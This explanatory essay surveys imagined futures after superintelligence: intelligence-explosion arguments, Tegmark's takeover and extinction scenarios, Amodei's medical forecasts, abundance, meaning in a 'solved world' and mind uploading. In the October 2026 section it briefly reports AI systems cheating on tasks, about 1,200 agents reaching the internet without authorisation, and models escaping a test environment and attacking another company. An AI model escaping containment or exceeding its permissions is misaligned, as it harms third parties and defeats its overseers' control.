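# Life after superintelligence: cured disease, uploaded minds or human extinction

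## What superintelligence is and which futures have been imagined after it

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a collection of systems, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has built one. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about what life would be like afterwards. Some expect great material abundance and an end to most disease, some expect people to copy their minds into computers, and some expect machines that do not care about us to cause human extinction. Others think humans would survive but no longer be in charge, or that the world would change slowly. The debate goes back to the 1960s and relies on a small set of terms.

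### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI that would outdo the best humans in nearly every field, from chemistry to military strategy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Most writers place another stage before superintelligence, called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. An AGI could do the work of both a tax accountant and a software engineer about as well as a competent person in either job.

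An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its makers or users intend. If a hospital asks for a shorter waiting list, an aligned system finds ways to treat patients sooner, while a misaligned one might delete names from the list. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Which Future?* (2026), describes technical alignment as work on the AI systems themselves to make them do what the user intends without undesirable side effects. Alignment in this sense does not make a system good for everyone, since an AI aligned with a dictator does what the dictator wants.

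In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, whether or not humans survive. For example, AI systems that run the world's power grids, banks and weapons could stop obeying any government, with nobody able to switch them off. Extinction means the death of every human. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that also covers any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as machines keeping the surviving humans in captivity forever.

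An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Suppose a first system needs a year to design a better one, the better one needs six months to design a third, and each later generation halves the time again. The total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … years, which stays below two years however many generations follow. Real machines would run short of chips and electricity early in this series. If each generation were harder to design than the last, the times could also lengthen instead, in which case there would be no intelligence explosion.

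The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and after which our present models of the world stop working. For example, a forecaster might project computer speeds from past trends but would have no basis for extending the projection beyond the year in which machines do the inventing. Writers often treat "technological singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as names for the same chain of events, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) do, but "explosion" refers only to the speed of change, while Vinge's term also implies a limit on what anyone can know.

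### From Good to Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defines this as a machine that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

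If we accept the definition, the step to a better machine follows easily. The step from a better machine to an intelligence explosion needs more support, because the definition doesn't specify how large the next improvement will be or how long it will take. Sixty years later, researchers are still arguing about both.

Vinge took up the argument in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium but did not accept Good's proviso. He wrote that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty-year period ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

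Vinge saw four routes to superintelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building pure AI, because the hardest design problems are already solved in humans. He also distinguished a human-like mind that merely runs faster ("weak superhumanity") from one that is better in kind, and doubted that a sped-up dog's mind would reach one human insight even after a thousand years of thought. He did not think anyone could stop the process, since a country that banned an advance in automation would only ensure that someone else got it first. In the one alternative he allowed, people would fail to automate the design work that keeps hardware improving, and would get very powerful machines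 and a golden age, followed by an end of progress.

Other writers expected people to join the machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined that people could move their minds into machines, and he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected humans to merge with machine intelligence and the singularity to arrive in 2045. In either future, it would be unclear whether humans had survived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to Good's proviso in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals could destroy humanity, so people should solve the problem of controlling one before they build it.

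### AI in October 2026

As of early October 2026, no AI system far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work, but AI systems now do much of the work of building AI. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). GovAI's summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, and that OpenAI's systems now routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. In 2023, the best systems managed only tasks that take a person seconds, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos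 anos* (2026). The companies produced their own figures, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The systems also still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks. In one incident, about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents reached the internet without authorisation, and OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models.

According to GovAI's summary, more than 20 researchers published a paper on 28 September 2026, writing in a personal capacity. They include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Their main argument is that AI researchers, unlike human ones, can be copied. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, but once AI reaches expert level, a single company's computers could run the equivalent of millions more. The researchers estimate that if nothing got in the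 way, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. According to Exame, they think the intelligence explosion has not begun, but that the newest systems are probably nearing the turning point.

Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they also call it far from certain. Shortages of computing power, hard-to-automate tasks and diminishing returns are among the things they say could prevent it. They also list training time, since a large model takes three months or more to train. Models could not be replaced at the pace of the five-week figure unless AI also shortened training runs or found improvements that need no new run.

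The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model of a loop five times too weak, each gain in ability produces a further gain one-fifth as large, so the total levels off at 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25 times the first gain. If each gain produced another at least as large, the total would grow without limit. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

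The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects for a different reason. He argues that handing tasks to AI does not automate the whole research process, and that automating the process need not speed up progress. He points out that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. The highest level of automation on Anthropic's scale remains at 0%. He admits that the software precedent, which is only about a year old, guarantees nothing. The writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects soon, with or without an intelligence explosion.

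### Two ways to sort the futures

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts humanity's possible futures, with or without AI, into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. On a plateau, the human condition settles near some level and stays there, as in Vinge's golden age without further progress. In posthumanity, technology transforms the basic features of human life, including human biology.

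Bostrom also conjectures that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If he is right, a plateau short of superintelligence can last for ever only if something stops the research or some barrier makes superintelligence impossible. Nielsen leans the other way, arguing that the number of possible technologies grows explosively, that people will invent only a tiny fraction of them, and that ideas and institutions therefore shape which ones arrive. Both could be right, since many different inventions can provide the same capability, but Nielsen's view leaves people more room to influence which technologies they get.

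In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark divided the possibilities more finely, into twelve scenarios centred on AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Some scenarios include cyborgs, which are part human and part machine, and uploads, which are computer models of particular people's brains meant to continue those people's minds. The scenarios can be compared using three questions.

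| Scenario | Is superintelligence built? | Who holds power? | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences, under property rights | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | The AI, openly | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | None mentioned | Humans, cyborgs and uploads, without property | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | The AI, but only to block a second superintelligence | Yes |
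| Protector god | Yes | The AI, in hiding | Yes |
| Enslaved god | Yes | The humans who confine the AI | Yes |
| Conquerors | Yes | The AI | No |
| Descendants | Yes | The AIs, as humanity's heirs | No |
| Zookeeper | Yes | The AI | Some do |
| 1984 | No | A human surveillance state | Yes |
| Reversion | No | Humans in a pre-technological society | Yes |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | No |

Eight of Tegmark's twelve scenarios contain a superintelligence. An AI rules outright in five of them, and at least some humans survive in three of those five, so in his scheme humans can lose control without dying out. These counts don't indicate how likely each outcome is, since one scenario could be more likely than the other eleven combined.

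The two schemes overlap only in part, and none of the twelve scenarios matches Bostrom's recurrent collapse. "1984", "Reversion" and "Gatekeeper" resemble his plateau, though in "Gatekeeper" a superintelligence enforces it. "Descendants" counts as extinction if survival requires human bodies, but arguably as posthumanity if one accepts, as the last humans in the scenario do, that the AIs are their worthy children.

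### Survival, control and welfare

Human survival, control and welfare vary separately across these futures, so the futures can't be ranked on a single line from best to worst, with each thinker placed along it as an optimist or a pessimist. Humans survive without control under both the benevolent dictator and the zookeeper, but most people are content under the first and miserable under the second. In "1984", humans survive and keep control over machines, but live under total surveillance. In the enslaved god scenario, humans control immense wealth, and whether life is good depends on which humans control it.

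Minds could survive and still fare badly. Vinge wrote that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He imagined minds equivalent to human ones serving as parts of larger machines, some with a single-minded dedication that would put a person of his time in a mental hospital. Human welfare may not be the only kind that counts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes digital beings worthy of moral consideration among the challenges ahead.

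The same paper lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy alongside opportunities to improve quality of life dramatically. Hinton, Clark and their co-authors likewise expect that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years and, at the extreme, could lead to human extinction. Both expectations assume that AI will become very powerful very quickly, so anyone who accepts that premise has reason to be both more hopeful about medicine and more afraid for human survival. For example, one forecaster might give a 60% chance that AI ends most disease within a few decades and a 20% chance that it kills everyone, while another who thinks AI will change little might put those chances at 5% and 1%.

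## The case for cured disease and material abundance

If AI systems could do the work of scientists and engineers, and companies could run millions of them at once, a century of research might take a decade. The most detailed account of what people would gain is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has worked in biology and neuroscience. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and he admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits.

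### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, uses a computer as a remote employee would, works on a task for days or weeks without help, and can direct laboratory equipment or people. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as ten million people. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he wrote that it might be one to two years away.

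He doesn't think such a country would transform the world within days. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but experiments and factories would still take time, so his forecasts don't depend on an intelligence explosion. He also rejects the claim that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because social obstacles or a lack of data would hold progress back. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

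To work out how much faster, he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is what one more unit of it adds while the other inputs stay fixed. An air force with 100 planes and 50 pilots gains a lot from another pilot, but one with 50 planes and 100 pilots gains nothing. Amodei proposes that we ask the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He lists five factors that could run short, as planes do in the second air force:

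- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a clever scientist, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately buys only about ten more days.
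- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked.
- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Most of these limits can loosen with time. Powerful AI might invent a test on cells in a dish that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help physicists build a bigger accelerator sooner. Amodei therefore expects these limits, except for physical law, to hold AI back heavily at first and less later.

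### Why biology might move ten times faster

Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new ways of measuring things. He argues that the many biologists who doubt AI can do much for them have the wrong kind in mind, a program that analyses data but can't improve it.

He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as cheap genome sequencing, CRISPR, which edits genes in living organisms, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some came from small projects that nobody had thought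 promising. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers spent part of those 25 years on experiments that showed what the bacterial sequences do, so a shortage of clever people doesn't explain the whole delay. Amodei also picked his examples from successes, and it is easier to see in hindsight that somebody could have had an idea sooner.

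If biologists made ten major discoveries a year instead of one, they would have 50 to 100 of them within 5 to 10 years. Amodei concludes that medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". His conclusion assumes that the rest of biology speeds up too. If the discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at today's pace, the overall rate would be only 5.5 times today's (½ × 10 + ½ × 1), giving about 27 to 55 years of progress in 5 to 10. Amodei avoids this lower figure by claiming that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the big discoveries.

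He stops at ten because some experiments have to happen in sequence. If a treatment needs eight six-month rounds of animal tests, each building on the last, the work takes four years however many AIs take part, although a thousand such projects can run side by side. So he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. He expects clinical trials to slow progress less than people fear, since a drug that works very well needs a smaller study.

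### What Amodei expects medicine to achieve

Amodei's forecasts cover the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives.

| Condition | What he expects | What he thinks might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains |
| Cancer | Possible falls of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases | Rare and difficult cancers |
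| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing may cure most of it in living people | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage that patients already have |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Better treatment of most cases | None named |
| Mental illness | Cure or prevention of most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions linked to brain structure, such as psychopathy |
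| Ageing | A human lifespan of about 150 years | Doubt, since nobody could confirm it within ten years |

He writes that the list doesn't come from any rigorous method and "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details". He bases some of the forecasts on past trends, so they can be checked. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he infers that people are on course to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% fall would take almost 150 years, so his cancer figure needs more progress than the compressed century he argues for.

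The lifespan forecast also starts from a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years during the twentieth century, so another doubling would bring it to 150. Amodei concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, while the next would require slowing ageing. He points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and to turtles that live for 200 years. But a 50% increase would extend a 75-year human life to only about 112 years, and the turtles' lifespan does not show that a person could live to 150.

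### Longevity escape velocity

Amodei adds that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity" and then live as long as they want, though he sees no guarantee that biology allows it. Escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Suppose a 60-year-old woman can expect to live another 25 years. If medicine adds half a year per year, she has 25 − 10 + 5 = 20 years left at 70. If it adds 1.2 years per year, she has 25 − 10 + 12 = 27 years left at 70, more than she had at 60.

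In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey derived the threshold from death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10% a year, a person's risk would stop rising, because 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. Cancer death rates are falling only a fifth as fast.

The first treatments for aging wouldn't have to be very good. *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (de Grey, 2007) gives an example in which doctors in 2031 treat a group of 60-year-olds and double the 30 years they have left. By 2051 these patients are 80, with the bodies of 60-year-olds. The old treatment would now help them much less, because it repairs only some kinds of damage and the other kinds have built up for 80 years. But researchers have had 20 years to improve the treatment, and the better version makes the patients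 biologically 40 again. Mice couldn't escape aging this way, because trebling an old mouse's remaining year would give researchers only two more years to find something better.

The outcome depends on whether the treatments improve quickly enough. De Grey cites aviation as a precedent for rapid improvement. Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years after the first powered flight, the first commercial jet followed 22 years later, and Concorde 20 years after that. But Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and no supersonic airliner has replaced it, so steady progress can also end. De Grey's own timetable has slipped too. In 2004 he thought it highly likely that researchers would treble the remaining lifespan of ageing mice within ten years if they received perhaps $100 million a year, but nobody had done it by 2014.

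Faster research would make escape velocity more plausible. On Amodei's figures, life expectancy rose by about 0.35 years per calendar year during the twentieth century. Ten times that rate is 3.5 years, far above the one year per calendar year that escape velocity requires. But this calculation overstates the case, because saving children raises life expectancy at birth without adding to the years a 60-year-old has left. Ending ageing would not make people immortal either. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates that people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

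### Growth, energy and what would have to become cheap

Amodei thinks that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Health campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio, and some new technologies would be easier to deliver than the old ones. A single-dose malaria vaccine, for example, would be simpler to distribute than a drug that people need every time they fall ill.

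Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease, because economies are complex and subject to human constraints such as corruption. He is hopeful partly because some East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century after their governments made a few good decisions. AI advisers might help other governments do as well, and the spread of new technology might add another 10%. He calls the resulting 20% annual growth a "dream scenario" that won't happen by default, and believes it would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per person for the region, 20% growth produces about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure, which population growth would lower, is close to China's income of around $13,000. Reaching the United States' $75,000 would take 20 years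 at the same pace. Amodei acknowledges that automation could also hurt countries that haven't yet industrialised, but leaves that problem to economists and policymakers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that ideas and the energy to carry them out have long been the two fundamental limits on progress. He expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and thinks that with good governance people could then in theory have anything else. Once people have built the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, he suggests, those robots could mine, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. As the construction of data centres is automated, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity.

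AI would be very cheap if its price only had to cover electricity. According to Altman, an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity of almost 20,000 queries. A long research task would use far more electricity than one query, and today's price also has to cover chips, buildings and staff.

Cheap intelligence alone wouldn't make most things cheap. Suppose a house costs $400,000, of which $40,000 pays for design and paperwork, $120,000 for building work, $120,000 for materials and $120,000 for land. Free intelligence would remove only the first $40,000. Robots that cost almost nothing would remove the cost of building work too, and if they also mined and processed the materials with nearly free energy, the price would drop to about $120,000. The land would cost as much as before, or more if richer buyers competed for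 it. Material abundance therefore requires cheap robots and energy as well as cheap intelligence, and even then some goods would stay scarce.

Energy is the least explained part of Altman's argument. The German technology news site heise online pointed out in *Altman* that he doesn't say where the energy would come from, although he and OpenAI are investing in nuclear fusion. In a later interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed why energy is the binding constraint on building chips. If energy limits the supply of chips, intelligence can't become abundant before energy does.

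The two executives also differ on jobs. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear but thinks people will find new ones, as they did after the industrial revolution. Amodei agrees for the short term. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, people who do the remaining 10% become more productive and better paid. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this no longer holds and today's economic system no longer makes sense. He thinks a universal basic income might be part of the answer but doesn't claim to know the rest.

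### The solved world and the problem of purpose

Even if people had enough money without working, they might not know what to do with their lives. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what would then give life meaning. In the "solved world" he describes, no practical task needs human effort, and technology can reshape human nature itself. Older utopias usually kept some scarcity or illness and imagined that people would handle it better, whereas Bostrom's has no practical problems left.

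Losing paid work is a smaller difficulty than losing the practical reasons for most of what people do in their free time. People exercise to stay fit, study to understand something, and look after their children because the children need it. In a solved world, a pill could keep people fit and a machine could give them the knowledge. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, so that parents who insisted on raising their child themselves would slightly harm the child.

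Bostrom offers more elaborate answers for people with stricter requirements for a meaningful life, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. People who only want to feel good could have safe, permanent bliss through direct changes to the brain, which could also give them a feeling of meaning. Those who regard that as cheating could enhance their minds and spend their time appreciating art and science. If they eventually ran out of great art, smaller pleasures such as a cup of tea would still be enjoyable every day. People who want to strive and risk failure could play games or climb mountains under rules that forbid technological help, just as climbers already don't count a helicopter ride to the top of Everest as climbing it.

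Someone who wants to make a real difference to others is harder to satisfy. In one of Bostrom's solutions, one person arranges to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, which gives the climber something useful to do. The reviewer finds this gimmicky and suggests a more natural version, playing for a team that one's community cares about. Bostrom also considers rituals and promises that a machine can't carry out for us. If a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a robot couldn't do it for them.

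The reviewer doubts that even games would survive. If scientists could calculate from a person's genes and training exactly how much she will be able to lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would hold little suspense. He prefers the zones Bostrom mentions only in passing, where people give up the technology and can really fail or die. But someone dying in a crevasse there might change her mind and call for rescue. Agatonović (2025) worries about the loss of work, which has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. A reviewer in Arena Magazine's *a solved world* thinks Bostrom should have asked how beings other than humans would fare, since any humans who lived to see such a world would change.

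Amodei finds the question of meaning easier than that of income. He writes that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind, and that meaning comes mostly from relationships. Chess supports him to some extent, since people still enjoy it decades after computers began to beat the world champion. But chess players today also have jobs and families that need them, and in Bostrom's world they wouldn't. The parenting example also challenges Amodei's appeal to relationships. If a machine would raise a child better, a parent can't justify raising the child herself by pointing to the child's need for care, though she could still say that the child wants her in particular. Altman similarly claims that people are hard-wired to care about other people and don't care very much about machines. That might not remain true once people could redesign their own minds.

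### Alignment and who gets the gains

All three authors describe what happens if AI does what people want, and none claims that it certainly will. Amodei writes about a world in which "everything goes right". He assumes that an aligned AI wouldn't break laws or harm people to finish its research sooner, and treats an unaligned one as a separate subject. In his companion essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he remains optimistic, but only if AI leaders and governments are candid with people and take the threats more seriously than they do now. Bostrom assumes safe development and good use of the resulting wealth because he wants to know what problems would remain.

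Altman treats alignment as unfinished work, and proposes that developers first find a way to guarantee that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. In July 2026, days after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Altman said that the singularity had begun and would be "hugely positive" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The analyst Brian Jackson replied that the models had only pursued a task that people gave them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. That makes the attack poor evidence that the singularity has arrived, but it also means that a system can do serious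 damage without any goals of its own.

These conditions lower the probability of the hopeful future, even for a reader who accepts every forecast about it. Such a reader might give a 90% chance that aligned AI would end most disease, but only a 50% chance that AI will be aligned. The chance that AI will be aligned and also end most disease is then 45%.

Altman, de Grey and Amodei also assume that somebody will share the gains. Altman wants no person, company or country to hold too much of the power, but leaves open how to prevent it. De Grey warns that if only some people could get rejuvenation treatments, it could cause large-scale violence. He hopes governments will pay for wide access with the money they save on pensions once nobody grows frail. Amodei says it would be a terrible moral failure if rich countries kept the benefits to themselves, and expects voters and falling prices to spread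 new treatments within those countries. Between countries, he wants a coalition of democracies to gain a military lead through AI and offer AI's benefits to countries that support the coalition. That plan gives governments a reason to join only if the coalition can withhold some benefits from those that refuse, and the people living under those governments would get sick in the meantime.

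## The case for living on as uploaded minds

Even if medicine ended ageing, people could still die in a fall or a car crash. Some people therefore want to upload their minds to computers, where copies could survive the loss of any one machine. Kurzweil told Rolling Stone that "a person is a mind file" and that "we have no backup". He started thinking about how to bring back the dead while mourning his father.

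### From a brain to a running program

An upload, or whole brain emulation, reproduces the internal dynamics of the entire brain as well as its outward behaviour. A chatbot trained on a dead man's letters might sound like him, but nothing inside it would correspond to his neurons. Kurzweil expects people to make avatars with the memories and behaviour of the dead, according to Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, doubt that anyone could rebuild a brain from recordings of a life. A lifetime of recordings contains less than 200 trillion bits, while a brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, each with its own strength. That is fewer than two bits to describe each synapse, with none left to specify which neurons it connects.

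Their roadmap depends on the hypothesis that nobody has to understand how the whole brain produces thought. Researchers would only need a full list of its parts and connections, and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. The economist Robin Hanson, in a talk on *The Age of Em*, compares this to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer who doesn't understand the software can still run it unchanged by writing a program that imitates the old machine.

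The procedure would have five steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians remove it, fix the tissue with chemicals or freeze it so that the fine structure survives, and cut it into pieces small enough for a microscope.
2. Scan it. Microscopes image every slice. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought that the images would have to show details about 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick.
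3. Turn the scan into a model. Software corrects distortions, traces each neuron from slice to slice, identifies its type and its synapses, and estimates how strongly each synapse passes on signals.
4. Run the model. A computer repeatedly works out what each neuron does next from the signals it has just received.
5. Connect a body. A robot, or a simulated body in a virtual world, supplies sights, sounds and touch and carries out the upload's movements.

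The third step may need more than the scan. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, lists recordings of living neurons as a separate requirement, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how fast a neuron recovers after it fires. Researchers would therefore have to record a patient's neurons before she died, or learn from other brains how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its appearance. Sandberg and Bostrom make such inference a milestone, followed by emulations of worms and insects, then mice, larger mammals and finally people. Researchers could train an animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation retained what the animal had learned.

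### Destructive scanning and gradual replacement

The procedure above destroys the brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom see little prospect of a scan that leaves it intact. Magnetic resonance imaging is the only candidate that works from outside the skull, but in living tissue it can't resolve anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, because water molecules drift during the scan. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 150 times narrower. Live Forever Club reports that Kurzweil expects tiny robots to enter living brains and copy their data in the early 2040s. But Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that a fibre network able to carry readings from all the neurons would take up about 41% as much space as the blood in the brain, and might block the blood flow.

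In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec proposes replacing the brain bit by bit while the patient is awake. A robot surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models them, and feeds the program the same inputs as the neurons. The patient then presses a button that puts the program in the neurons' place. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. By the end her skull is empty and the computer is doing all her thinking, although she never lost her train of thought.

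A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 860 million clumps of 100. At one clump per second, the operation would take 27 years, so the surgeon would have to work on many clumps at once. The button is also a weak test, since people probably wouldn't notice the loss of 100 neurons either. Moravec (1989), *After Life*, describes a second version with a better test, in which the surgeon works through the brain in layers and compares the program's signals with those of the original tissue until they match almost perfectly.

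Sandberg and Bostrom accept that gradual replacement might calm people who fear that a copy wouldn't be conscious or wouldn't be them, though philosophers dispute whether it should. But gradual replacement is much harder than destructive scanning, because the equipment has to read a living, changing brain while standing in for parts of it. Anyone who had such equipment could use it to take a brain apart and scan it, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first uploads to come from destructive scans.

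### What an upload would gain

The main attraction of uploading is protection against death. Moravec thinks that anyone with enough copies in different places would be very unlikely to die permanently. If accidents destroyed one computer in a hundred each year, the chance of losing four independent copies in the same year would be one in 100 million (0.01⁴). But a war or a software attack could destroy all four together, so the real risk would be higher. A person restored from a backup would also lose every experience since it was made.

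In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says that uploads in virtual reality need never feel hunger, physical pain or disease. Mental illness could persist, though, because a faithful copy of a depressed person's brain would presumably be depressed too, until somebody learned how to treat the copy.

Computers could also run an upload faster than a biological brain runs. At a thousand times human speed, an upload would live through a subjective year in about 8.8 hours. A student who started a six-year medical course at nine on Monday morning could finish it early on Wednesday afternoon, as long as the teachers were equally fast. A ten-minute chat with an ordinary human would feel like a week to the upload. According to Hanson, doubling the speed takes about twice the hardware, so a subjective year would cost roughly the same at any speed.

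An upload could travel as a signal. A laser would carry it to Mars in about 3 to 22 minutes, and the upload wouldn't notice the journey because it wouldn't be running on the way. It could also leave a copy at home, and Moravec thinks the two copies could later merge their memories. But thieves could copy an upload too. According to io9, Hanson worries that they would torture stolen copies for their secrets or make them compete with the original.

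Moravec expects uploaded people to change. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster would first have to change her capacity for boredom, and later enlarge her memory. Eventually, he expects uploads to adopt so many of one another's skills and memories that each remembers mostly other people's experiences, and he expects life, death and identity to lose their present meaning. Little of the original person would remain even if nothing ever killed her, which is a strange result for someone who wanted to avoid dying. In *Mind Children*, he presented the surgery as a way for humans to join the computers they can't beat. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books called the passage one of the book's "more horrific".

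### Why superintelligence matters for uploading

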